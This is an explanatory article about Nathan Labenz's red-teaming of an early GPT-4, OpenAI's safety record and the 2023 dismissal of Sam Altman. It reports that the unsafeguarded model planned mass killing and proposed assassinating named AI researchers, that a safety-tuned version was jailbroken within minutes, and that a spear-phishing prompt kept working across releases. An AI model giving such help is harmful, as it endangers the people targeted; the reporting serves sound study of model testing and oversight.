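# Nathan Labenz on OpenAI, Sam Altman and the strategies of the frontier AI labs

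## Who Labenz is and what he saw while testing GPT-4

Nathan Labenz is an American technology entrepreneur and podcast host who has commented at length on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the autumn of 2022 he spent two months testing GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. The testing and the way it ended gave him a view of the company that few outsiders had. He kept part of the story to himself until November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days.

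Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard and built several technology products before Waymark, whose software turns a written brief into a video advertisement. He ran Waymark until 2022. In *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution from two weeks after GPT-4's launch, Labenz says he had decided that AI would beat the editing tools his company had been building. He dropped his duties as chief executive to work on AI, cancelled board meetings and offered the directors an introductory AI course instead. After about six months, things inside the company were breaking. He promoted a long-time colleague to run it and kept the AI research for himself, so he had whole weeks free when GPT-4 arrived.

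His podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, followed in 2023. He interviews founders and researchers on it, and he came to call himself an "AI scout", someone who surveys AI capabilities across the field and reports on them without joining a camp. He described moving from running a start-up to building AI applications to studying AI in general in his introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan on The 80,000 Hours Podcast*. Rob Wiblin interviewed him in November 2023 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Labenz told him that he had tried to have no major blind spots in his understanding of AI, but he thought the field had since grown too fast for any one person to manage that.

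Labenz has had commercial ties to the companies he judges. From early 2022 Waymark paid OpenAI a couple of thousand dollars a month for a support programme, and OpenAI featured Waymark on its website as a customer. In the account that 80,000 Hours broadcast, Labenz said he had kept quiet about a weakness he found in GPT-4 partly because his team was proud of the listing and he did not want to damage the relationship. This tie gave him a reason to go easy on OpenAI, which if anything makes his criticism of it more credible. OpenAI's rival Anthropic has since sponsored his podcast under its Claude brand, which is a reason to treat his later praise of Anthropic with care.

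### OpenAI's board and its red team

In 2022 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Its board could dismiss the chief executive, and its directors answered not to investors but to the mission of safely developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft had nonetheless invested a billion dollars before Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, joined the board in 2021, as Labenz noted when he introduced her in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay published days after Altman's dismissal, Labenz stressed that the directors had no equity and little or no pay, so they could act against commercial pressure if they had to. OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control but dropped that plan in May 2025, a reversal Labenz discussed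 in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*.

A red team attacks a system on purpose to find its flaws before someone else does. The term is common in cybersecurity. Red-teaming a language model mostly involves typing requests for things it should not provide and recording its responses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company began recruiting testers for GPT-4 in August 2022 and ended up with more than 50 experts in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. The report lists Labenz among them.

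The version he tested behaved as it did because of how it was trained. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, which produces a system that continues text and often ignores what the user wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the model towards highly rated answers. Labenz explained in the 80,000 Hours broadcast that if raters reward only fulfilling the request, nothing in the process separates a decent request from a heinous one, and developers have to teach refusal in an additional step. He calls a model without that step "purely helpful".

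OpenAI never told the testers how it had trained the model they were given, so the label is Labenz's inference. It fits what OpenAI published later, which distinguished "GPT-4-early", tuned to follow instructions, from "GPT-4-launch", tuned for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Two months with an early GPT-4

Labenz got access to the model as an OpenAI customer. In late August 2022, at nine in the evening Pacific time, OpenAI emailed Waymark with access to a new model under a code name, and he stayed up for hours using it. Over the following weeks, he mainly tested it by replaying consultations whose outcome he already knew. He had the model act as a doctor, an immigration lawyer or a mechanic, played himself, and compared its advice with the advice he had once paid for. In one session he described a blob of white material that a dentist had left on the back of a tooth. The model mentioned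 the ultraviolet light that dentists use to harden such material, a detail he had forgotten, and recommended removing it in nearly the same way a second dentist had.

He began calling this "human-level, but not human-like" intelligence. In a routine customer interview, someone at OpenAI asked him whether the model might be useful for knowledge work. He answered that he already preferred it to going to a doctor. The question bothered him because it suggested that the staff had not understood what they had made. He asked whether he could join a safety review, and OpenAI let him into the red team's Slack channel.

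The red team disappointed Labenz. He counted about 30 participants and thought that only half were engaged and that most had little skill in prompting, which means wording requests to get the best work from a model. One tester reported that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and Labenz blamed bad prompts. OpenAI gave little direction or feedback. Labenz worked 80 hours a week for two months without pay, and for a while he wrote about half the posts in the channel.

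Later reporting supports part of this account. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article, drew on interviews with more than a dozen testers, including Labenz. They had each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and most were paid about $100 an hour. At the pace he describes, Labenz would have spent about 700 hours. His count of 30 people could be consistent with OpenAI's figure of more than 50, since the testing ran for six months and he saw only the first two.

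The testers disagreed about the quality of the exercise. Many of those who spoke to Murgia called OpenAI's assessment rigorous, and several security specialists saw the answers become considerably safer over the months, an improvement Labenz would mostly have missed. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher on the same red team, was closer to Labenz's view, arguing in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that this kind of testing had to go further.

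The early GPT-4 model refused nothing, which struck Labenz as much as its power did. A standard opening test was to ask how to kill as many people as possible, and the model answered. He later asked older systems the same question, and they answered too, but only in a shallow way that they could not develop further, while GPT-4 could keep up the conversation for ten rounds.

Labenz then played an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the technology down. The model first made mild suggestions, such as raising awareness and writing articles. He complained that these would work too slowly, and within a few exchanges the model proposed targeted assassination. When he asked who the targets should be, it named real people in the field and gave a reason for each.

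Labenz is the only source for that exchange. He described it twice, eight months apart, and his accounts differ only on how hard he pushed the model. In the March 2023 Cognitive Revolution episode he said it had not taken much, but in November he said he had pressed the model to be more radical. The general behaviour, however, is well documented. OpenAI published part of GPT-4-early's answer to a question about killing the most people for one dollar, which is nearly the same as Labenz's test, alongside the launch version's refusal. The company also wrote that the early model carried increased risks in planning attacks.

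Late in the project, the testers received a version with "-safety" in its name and a note to expect refusals across all the unsafe categories. Labenz found that it refused requests in their bluntest form and little else. Everything he tried after that got through within minutes and took no special skill. OpenAI's staff replied that they could not reproduce the failure and asked whether he was using the right model, so he sent them screenshots. OpenAI has confirmed that its testers had access to versions with unfinished safeguards, but the account of how badly this one performed is Labenz's own.

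He nevertheless told OpenAI that he supported the release of GPT-4. He thought the good would far outweigh the bad, because the model was too weak to do catastrophic harm even with no safeguards. One experiment in particular led him toward this view. The model could process only about 8,000 tokens at a time, roughly 45 minutes of speech, so he gave it the ability to run code and delegate parts of a task to new copies of itself. It began delegating immediately but failed at simple tasks. Queen Elizabeth II had just died, and he asked whether she was still alive. The model's code fetched relevant web pages and searched their headlines for one exact phrase, which it did not find. The model concluded that she was alive, and its own checking step approved the answer.

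The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI to see whether it could copy itself and gather resources unaided. OpenAI reported that the model probably could not do so yet. Labenz considered the center's work better evidence than his own.

Labenz saw capability growing much faster than control, and he warned that without advances in safety, GPT-4's successor might be too dangerous to release. He asked the staff who ran the project whether OpenAI had set conditions that GPT-4 must meet before launch, and what the company would do if it still could not control later models. They politely told him that there was a plan but that they could not discuss it. He replied that he was not asking for training methods or the size of the model, only for some reason to believe that control would keep pace with capability, but they still declined.

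This refusal is weaker evidence about OpenAI's safety work than it must have seemed to Labenz at the time. A company with a secret product has ordinary reasons to tell outside testers little, as he acknowledged in the March 2023 Cognitive Revolution episode. Within weeks of leaving the project, he had begun to think the plan was better than it had looked. But the refusal did leave him with nobody on the project who could answer his question.

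### The conversation with a board member

Labenz told the project staff that they had put him in an uncomfortable position and he would have to raise the matter with someone above them. By his account, they did not forbid it. He then consulted a few friends in AI safety, who had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible summary of what it could do. They advised him to stay within the chain of command and go to the board, which they said included people who took the dangers seriously. They put him in touch with a director, whom he has not named.

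Labenz expected the director to know the model nearly as well as he did. The director had seen a demonstration and had heard that the model was good, but had never used it. Labenz remembers the director saying, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to." Labenz, a small customer, had been using it for two months. He urged the director to try the model first, and then to find out why control lagged so far behind capability. The director thanked him and promised to look into it.

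Soon afterwards, the staff who ran the red team called him to a video meeting and removed him from the team. They said they had heard he was talking to people outside OpenAI. He later worked out that a fellow tester had reported him, apparently because they feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more.

Labenz regards this as punishment for carefully escalating his concerns, and in the Cognitive Revolution essay he called for rules to stop labs from cutting off testers who report concerns. But OpenAI may have objected to his describing an unreleased model to outsiders, regardless of what he later told a director. His account does not settle which explanation is right, and the reason he says the staff gave him fits the second at least as well.

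The director wrote to Labenz once more. The OpenAI team had warned that Labenz was not to be trusted. The director thanked him for the feedback, told him he had been guilty of "indiscretions" (the exact word, Labenz says), and said the inquiry would continue internally. Labenz considered going to the press or a member of Congress and decided to wait.

Labenz is the only source for the conversation, the removal and the closing message. In March 2023 he had told his listeners that the programme "wound down", and did not mention a director or a dismissal. He explained to 80,000 Hours that telling the full story any earlier would have felt like an attack on OpenAI. He said he told it once the whole world was trying to understand Altman's firing, though he thought the two were at most indirectly connected. His reason is believable, but it means he first told the full story in public a year after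 the events.

Labenz himself said that the remark about access felt "tattooed on my brain", but that the image might be somewhat corrupted because he had recalled it so many times. His memory of the word "indiscretions" is probably more reliable, since he says it came in a written note. The silence of former directors is weak evidence for or against his account, because Toner, one of several people on the board in 2022, told him in the April 2025 Cognitive Revolution interview that she still has a duty to keep the board's conversations confidential.

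## How far OpenAI's safety work and releases won his trust

When OpenAI removed Labenz from the red team in late 2022, he feared that its safety effort was negligent. A year later, in the Cognitive Revolution essay, he wrote that the company had earned "a lot of trust" from him. He changed his mind because of what the company had done in public since then, although its staff had still not answered his questions.

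The first thing to raise Labenz's trust was ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022 with GPT-3.5, although the stronger GPT-4 had finished training about three months earlier. Labenz had kept his red-team prompts and ran them on the first day. Users were already finding jailbreaks, wordings that get a model past its refusals, but these took some creativity, whereas the simplest tricks had worked on the "-safety" version of GPT-4. Labenz inferred that OpenAI was testing its controls on a weaker model first, and he emailed the team to say that this had made him much more positive. In a later message he warned them that showing testers a model like GPT-4 and telling them nothing could radicalise some of them. The team replied that they would do some things differently next time.

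Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's early work on deploying GPT-4, gave Labenz a plainer explanation on The Cognitive Revolution in May 2025. He said GPT-4 was not ready because the company had not finished its preparation and safety measures. His account supports Labenz's main point that OpenAI held back its best model partly for safety reasons. It is weaker support for the idea that ChatGPT was a deliberate proving ground, because Adler found it harder to explain why OpenAI had launched ChatGPT at all, and so quickly.

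More good news followed in 2023. In January Altman said publicly that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". Microsoft researchers published long studies of what GPT-4 could do, and Labenz wrote that he would probably have worked much less hard on the red team if he had known about them. In July OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which was to work out within four years how to control AI smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured, which Labenz valued at tens of millions of dollars, perhaps a hundred million. OpenAI and other developers also made commitments to the White House, including independent testing of models before release, which Labenz had argued for in his red-team report.

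He also liked OpenAI's position on regulation. The company wanted government to watch the largest training runs and leave research, small models and applications alone. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was similar, requiring developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Labenz, a self-described lifelong libertarian, thought this requirement was light enough. He guessed that ten companies at most would reach the threshold within a year or two. One of his podcast guests had worried about the burden, but Labenz roughly calculated that the guest's company could use 1,000 times more compute before it had to report anything.

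Critics accused OpenAI of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that only a large company could meet. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that the accusation was not credible because OpenAI was winning without such help. Its revenue had grown from about $25–30 million in 2022 to an annual rate of $1.5 billion, and GPT-4 still led by seven or eight points on a broad test of university-level knowledge. This is a weak rebuttal, since a company that is ahead may still want to keep others out. The narrow scope of the rules supports his view better.

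Labenz called OpenAI's effort "reasonable", which did not make it adequate, but he could no longer call it negligent. He had few ideas left for improving safety at the margin if the company kept to its main course. His evidence was uneven, because he had tested ChatGPT's refusals himself, but the Superalignment compute and the independent testing were still promises.

### The case for releasing models early

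Labenz had supported releasing GPT-4 because of that model's limits. By August 2023 he had also accepted OpenAI's general argument for releasing models early, which had once struck him as self-serving.

The argument starts from the three things that go into an AI model: data, computing power and an algorithm that uses the computing power to learn from the data. Data and computing power grow regardless of what the AI labs do. People upload more video every year, and for a long time gamers and cryptocurrency miners drove demand for the graphics chips that also train AI.

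Labenz thinks the algorithm is not hard to find. Nearly all of today's language models use the transformer, a design from 2017, and he believes the shortest versions run to fewer than 50 lines of code. Flamingo, an early DeepMind model that combined images and text, looked to him like something a hobbyist had soldered together, but it worked. Researchers were also getting competitive results by scaling up older designs. If someone banned the transformer, he expected researchers to find a substitute soon.

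If the labs keep their models to themselves while chips and data accumulate, whoever next finds a good method can make a much bigger jump than anyone is prepared for. This buildup is called the compute overhang. Releasing weaker models along the way lets people find out how others will use and abuse them while mistakes still do little harm. ChatGPT gave the public an intermediate step, arriving about halfway between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

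In 2022, Wiblin believed that every impressive release sped up the race. In his view, ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought AI to the attention of investors and businesses everywhere, and set a precedent for putting powerful models on the market quickly. Labenz replied that the background trends continue whether or not a lab shows what it has. Wiblin had changed his mind by then. He pointed out that AI papers were multiplying long before GPT-4, so lawmakers needed a product launch to tell them something was happening, but experts didn't. He added that so little work was being done on safety and policy that the attention might have helped it proportionally more.

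Labenz's reply shows that somebody would probably have built such systems eventually, but the releases may still have changed the pace, and OpenAI's own staff were not sure they hadn't. Adler described a "pretty big schism" inside the company between people who worried about what GPT-4 itself could do and people who worried that it would set off a race. OpenAI commissioned a panel of forecasters to estimate how a splashy or a quiet launch would affect the public's reaction. Adler thought the release gave many companies a commercial reason to race. He said that when another developer dropped a safeguard, that weighed on OpenAI's decision about whether to keep its own. The overhang argument also has an internal problem, because a release that attracts investment pays for more chips and so adds to the stock of compute that was supposed to be the danger.

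### What he still held against OpenAI

Labenz's most concrete complaint concerned spear-phishing, a fraud in which the attacker tailors messages to one person to extract sensitive information. During the red-team project, he had formally reported a prompt that got GPT-4 to conduct such an attack. He set a reminder to retry it after every update, and it worked on the launch version and the June 2023 version. Each time, he wrote to OpenAI and got a polite thank-you. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, finally refused the blatant form of the request but still complied with a milder one, without a jailbreak.

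He thought OpenAI could have fixed this at modest cost. He also asked whether it had any system for spotting such fraud at scale, and got no answer. He could imagine OpenAI having a decent defence, since by then anyone could do the same with uncensored copies of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. One request that he picked himself is weak evidence of how well GPT-4's safeguards worked overall. It is better evidence of what happened to red-team findings, because OpenAI had had the example for a year.

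He also wanted OpenAI to admit how little it could predict about its next model. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they train it with more compute, but they can't tell from that which tasks it will be able to do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said at GPT-4's launch that everyone there had a favourite task that the last version failed and they hoped the new one would manage. Altman told the Financial Times that he could not say exactly what GPT-5 would do that GPT-4 didn't. Labenz thinks much of the danger lies in abilities that nobody expected, and he asked OpenAI to publish how accurate its forecasts for GPT-4 had been. This complaint is hard to reconcile with his case for early release, which relies on each step being small, because a developer that cannot predict the next model's abilities does not know how big the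 step is.

Labenz's biggest criticism was of OpenAI's goal of building AGI. By November 2023 the company had rewritten its core values to put "AGI focus" first and declared anything that did not serve AGI out of scope, which he called misguided and ideological. AI capabilities were advancing faster than the ability to control them. GPT-4, connected to a remotely operated chemistry laboratory, could often make a requested chemical, yet its safeguards were strongest against things like racist remarks. Labenz thought AGI was probably no more than three breakthroughs away and might be only one. He doubted that what Altman had called "the most direct path to AGI" was the best one, and feared that staff would stop questioning the goal once it had become a company value.

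### A pause on scale, and narrower systems

Labenz describes himself as "an adoption accelerationist and a hyperscaling pauser". By the first half, he means that existing AI should be put into use much faster. Before telling his red-team story on the podcast in November 2023, he read out an insurance study of Waymo's driverless taxis. The taxis had caused no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have caused about four. He then described a study in which a version of GPT-4 beat human respondents on difficult medical image cases. The study's author wanted more research on how doctors and AI work together, but Labenz would have given people access straight away.

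The second half is the hyperscaling pause. He wrote that people were still finding out what GPT-4 could do, and questioned why anyone should rush to train a model 100 times bigger. He wanted researchers to spend the time on control and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. More scaling might make sense again once they could show their systems were reliable.

He also suggested building AI that is superhuman at one thing and poor at most others. A company could offer 20 separate assistants, one for coding, one for writing and so on, each with large gaps in what it knows. He credited the idea to the researcher Eric Drexler, who had set it out at length as "comprehensive AI services". Labenz conceded that users would lose the ability to ask one assistant anything, which they love about ChatGPT. But a system that beats people at everything seemed to him much less predictable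 than ten systems that each beat people at one thing.

Wiblin liked the idea but thought it could only delay a general system, because chips and data would keep spreading and some group would eventually build one. Labenz broadly agreed, and said a delay of at least a couple of years would be worth having.

Wiblin's objection is the overhang argument again, and it also applies to the hyperscaling pause, because chips accumulate while the labs hold off. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse raised a related worry with Labenz in mid-2024, in an interview he republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*. She had read that anyone could now reproduce GPT-2, a leading model of 2019, for $20. If training kept getting cheaper at that rate, anyone might be able to build a dangerous model by the end of a long pause. Labenz answered that companies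 could use their chips to serve existing models to the public, and that amateurs would struggle to follow because frontier training takes enormous datasets and very good teams. He guessed that openly available methods were a couple of years behind the leading labs. That is a fair defence of a short pause where amateurs are the concern, but a weaker one for the labs themselves, which could turn the same chips back to training as soon as the pause ended.

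In November 2023 he had said that by GPT-5 "all bets are off", but by mid-2024 he thought one more increase in scale would probably be fine, and favoured a pause either then or one generation later. Interpretability research had gone far better than he expected, and the next round of training was already under way, with no real chance of stopping it. He still thought specialisation was underrated, and gave the example of OpenAI's work with Harvey, a legal AI company. He recalled that perhaps 10–20% more compute had produced a model whose answers won well over 90% of comparisons with the standard one.

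### What became of the promises

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its two leaders, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time", as Fortune (2024) reported, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which OpenAI had promised it. In a Lawfare article published within days, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) noted that the company no longer had a team dedicated to keeping its products from destroying humanity. By August at least eight more people had left, including the co-founder John Schulman, according to a later Fortune (2024) article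 on the exodus of safety researchers.

Labenz's opinion of OpenAI fell, though not as far as Salib's. In the mid-2024 interview he said that the company was "becoming a real cause for concern", citing the departures and the non-disparagement clauses that restrained former employees from criticising it. He called its record mixed and said it had still done a lot of really good things. A year later he asked Adler what had happened to the Superalignment team, saying that people connected with it had publicly contradicted one another. Adler had no inside knowledge but believed Leike, whose account he summed up as a bit of everything getting worse over time. Labenz did not give his own view.

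Labenz had also trusted OpenAI because it supported regulation, but that support faded. Adler reminded him that Altman had suggested licensing the training of frontier models when he testified to Congress in 2023, and had since dropped the idea. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of very large and expensive models to put a safety plan on record, and could have made them liable if they behaved unreasonably and a catastrophe followed. The bill's scope was close to the narrow one Labenz had praised OpenAI for seeking. As Adler understood it, OpenAI's stated objection was that such rules should be federal, but he did not believe the company would have backed a federal version. Labenz found some of the leadership's changes of position "pretty striking", but neither money nor power seemed to him a satisfactory explanation of what the leaders wanted.

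Labenz was more hopeful about the company's structure. Fortune (2025) reported that former employees and charities had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. Adler and 11 other former employees had filed a brief opposing the plan in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Adler told Labenz that no price could clearly compensate for the loss of control, an argument Labenz found "quite compelling". OpenAI dropped the plan the week the episode came out. The nonprofit would instead control a new public benefit corporation, which has a stated public mission as well as a duty to shareholders.

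Labenz called this "a clear win" for Adler's side. He was surprised that many people greeted it with suspicion, and took their reaction as a sign of how little former staff now trusted the leadership. He guessed that Altman and his colleagues were improvising, with too little time for any one problem, and might still be sincere. He thought the episode proved that outside pressure on OpenAI works.

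OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. It valued the nonprofit foundation's stake at roughly $130 billion, and eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* put Microsoft's stake at 27%. The attorneys general won 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the most important concession requires the new company's directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders in safety and security decisions. The campaigners still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. That supports Labenz's point about pressure. It also suggests that the sceptics were right to wait for the terms, which were not final when he declared a win.

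## Sam Altman, the 2023 board crisis and who can stop a lab

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fortune (2023) listed the four directors behind the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner. They gave no further reasons. Most of the staff threatened to leave, probably for Microsoft, unless Altman came back. He returned within days. Three people left the board, and OpenAI opened an internal investigation.

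Labenz recorded his explanation for The Cognitive Revolution on 21 November, before the outcome was clear, and developed it with Wiblin six days later. He said he had no inside information about the decision itself.

Labenz guessed that two or three directors had wanted a different chief executive for some time. The board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, so the doubters needed a fourth vote, which Sutskever briefly gave them. Labenz thought this also explained the haste, since the others may have feared that Sutskever would change his mind, as he later did. Labenz supposed that Sutskever did so because he saw that the whole company was about to move to Microsoft, where AI would be no safer and he would have less influence.

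Labenz had one example of his own of how Altman had lost the board's trust. The director he met in 2022 had never used GPT-4, and Labenz was sure this person would have tried it if anyone had made clear how much it mattered. In the Cognitive Revolution essay he blamed the director for not trying it, but also wrote that such an episode could make a board see Altman as less than candid. He imagined several such episodes, in which Altman underplayed things but "probably" never lied outright. He thought his own complaint had at most "planted a seed", not caused the firing, and he doubted he was the only person to have raised such a concern.

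Labenz thought this was reason enough to dismiss the head of a very successful company, because the directors were choosing whom to trust with AGI. He compared the stakes to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when, as he tells it, President Kennedy resisted his advisers' recommendation to shoot first. If so much could one day depend on one person's judgement, a board couldn't settle for a chief executive who was candid only most of the time.

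Labenz was less sure what had motivated Sutskever. Journalists had reported that some researchers wrote to the board about a breakthrough, and Altman had publicly hinted at a recent advance. Labenz thought such an advance was the most likely trigger, though he called this speculation.

The board's silence baffled Labenz. He had heard that lawyers might have advised it, or that the directors feared their reasons would sound weak, but he thought they should have made their case anyway. He was "confident they had real reasons", but he feared they had hurt the cause of AI safety. They had used up their one emergency power, Altman was in a stronger position than before, and part of the technology industry, probably including some OpenAI staff, now associated AI safety with an attempt to wreck the company.

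### What later evidence did to his explanation

When Wiblin broadcast the interview in December, he warned that Labenz's explanation was in some tension with the reporting, and that almost every party to the dispute denied it concerned a specific disagreement over safety or strategy. Those denials are evidence against the idea that a breakthrough triggered the crisis. They weaken the rest of Labenz's explanation much less, because his argument was mainly about trust. Labenz had himself cited a similar denial from Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive.

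Toner gave her first long interview about the firing in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. She also said the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. About a month before that launch, Labenz had met a director who had only seen a demonstration of GPT-4. Toner and Labenz had no obvious reason to coordinate, and both describe a board that was badly informed in those few weeks. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, which checks her claims one by one, notes that Altman appears to accept her claim about ChatGPT.

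Toner also said Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund while he claimed to have no financial interest in the company. Labenz's essay had listed a similar possible cause among several others, that Altman was advancing other ventures contrary to what he had told the directors. According to another Fortune (2024) article, Toner also said he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes.

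In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published details of what Altman had told the board about GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of her account, describes a safety committee that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also run a test of GPT-4 in India that the committee hadn't approved, and Altman didn't mention it to the directors. Labenz had met a director who didn't know enough about GPT-4 to ask questions. In Hagey's account the directors received safety information that was partly false, which is a better reason to lose confidence in Altman than the lack of knowledge Labenz had seen for himself.

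Hagey's reporting also offers an explanation for the board's silence. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had given the board some of its most detailed evidence against Altman, and the directors felt they couldn't reveal that. They had counted on her to calm the staff while they looked for a new chief executive, but she led the revolt instead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose theory about the board's silence Labenz had passed on in 2023, concluded in *OpenAI #12* that the board had fired Altman for misleading and mistreating people, and that existential risk had played no part. Protecting Murati would explain why the board held back her evidence, but not why Toner couldn't have mentioned the ChatGPT launch in November 2023, as she did six months later.

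In April 2026 the New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken to more than 100 people around Altman. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said they had found no smoking gun, and that an accumulation of small, detailed patterns of behaviour had convinced people like Sutskever that Altman could not be trusted with the technology. Labenz had guessed almost exactly this two and a half years earlier. Farrow also agreed with Labenz that the old board had handled things badly and had not been transparent.

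Several of the people involved later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. In video testimony reported by CBS News, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", which concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also said he had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

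Labenz's account of Sutskever held up worst. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Sutskever's testimony that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing, so he didn't need a sudden breakthrough to push him. Toner named Sutskever's approach to her as a starting point for the decision, whereas Labenz had pictured him joining colleagues who had already made up their minds. The haste also has a simpler explanation. The Decoder reported that the directors wanted to act quickly because they feared Altman's power. They may also have worried that Sutskever would waver, but Labenz inferred this only from the outcome.

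Altman denied the central charge under oath, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and speaking of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers attacked his credibility using testimony from witnesses against him, some of whom had fallen out with him. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors had good reason to fire Altman.

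### Labenz's opinion of Altman

In November 2023 Labenz thought well of Altman. He wrote that he would trust him "more than most" to make the right decisions about AI, and told 80,000 Hours that Altman would be "pretty high up" his list if the world had to pick one person.

This came partly from a comparison Labenz made between leaving the red team and GPT-4's release. He checked Altman's cryptic public remarks about what was coming against what he had seen of the model, and found them mostly accurate. He also gave Altman credit for talking openly about extinction and for asking for regulation aimed at the largest models. Labenz pointed out that Altman had refused to argue that America must race because China would, even though that argument would have given him an excuse to do whatever he wanted. Altman had also helped set up a board that could dismiss him. Labenz said all this would be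 "quite a long con" if it were a scheme.

In the same conversation he called Altman "kind of a loose cannon". Altman had joked on Reddit that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally. Labenz found this funny, but could imagine the directors thinking that the best person for the job wouldn't have made the joke. His larger objection applied to anyone in Altman's position. He doubted that society should let "its most economically disruptive people" develop this technology without close supervision, and liked to cite Altman's own remark that nobody should trust any one person here.

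Later evidence counts against the favourable half of this judgement. Labenz had checked whether Altman told the public the truth about a model, while the complaints from Toner and Murati are about what he told colleagues about the company. A person can be reliable in public statements about a model but not in what he tells colleagues, which Labenz had almost no way to observe.

Altman has also shifted on the positions Labenz admired. Marantz said Altman used to urge the Biden White House to regulate AI more heavily, then joined in announcing huge data-centre projects as soon as Donald Trump took office. Altman once warned in blog posts that a misaligned AI could wipe out humanity, but his recent posts are about curing cancer. Farrow thought it fairly accurate to say Altman had gone from "the safety guy" to "the no regulation guy", though he said Altman would dispute that. Altman says he has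 had to adapt to changing circumstances.

Farrow doesn't think Altman is all that Machiavellian. He described a man who works out what the other person wants and tells them he wants it too, and said Altman had talked about the deep roots of being a people pleaser. That is close to Labenz's guess in May 2025 that the leadership was improvising and might be sincere. Even if Altman were sincere, and so easier to forgive, he would be just as hard to supervise, because a board needs to know which of his statements it can rely on. Labenz's case against trusting one person doesn't depend on that person being dishonest.

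### Employees as the last check

Wiblin read Labenz a passage by the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who had concluded from the crisis that OpenAI had no off button. The nonprofit board was supposed to be able to press one, but the for-profit company had shown it could rebuild itself elsewhere. Klein thought governments should do the job.

Labenz agreed about the board and added that the power had gone to the staff. He had been telling his contacts at OpenAI, "You are now the last check." The directors couldn't overrule employees who were all willing to quit, and he wasn't counting on governments to step in. Altman couldn't force anyone to work, and Labenz thought nearly any OpenAI employee could raise millions for a start-up with hardly a plan. The staff also knew what they were building, which almost nobody outside did. For the same reason, he had begun to question Anthropic's practice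 of keeping some secrets from most of its staff.

He thought the check would matter more as the route to AGI became clearer. Staff could argue about AGI only in the abstract while it was a vague idea, but once they could see the particular system they were about to build, they could ask whether they wanted that one. He hoped they wouldn't settle for the first AGI they could build, any more than people marry the first person they date.

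Wiblin worried that 95% of the staff might just focus on their work and go along with something they would have opposed if they had thought about it. Labenz replied that 5% would be enough. If 35 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees came forward together and said they were ready to give up their jobs or stock options to be heard, he expected the world to pay attention, even if they were unknown. He thought the government might also intervene.

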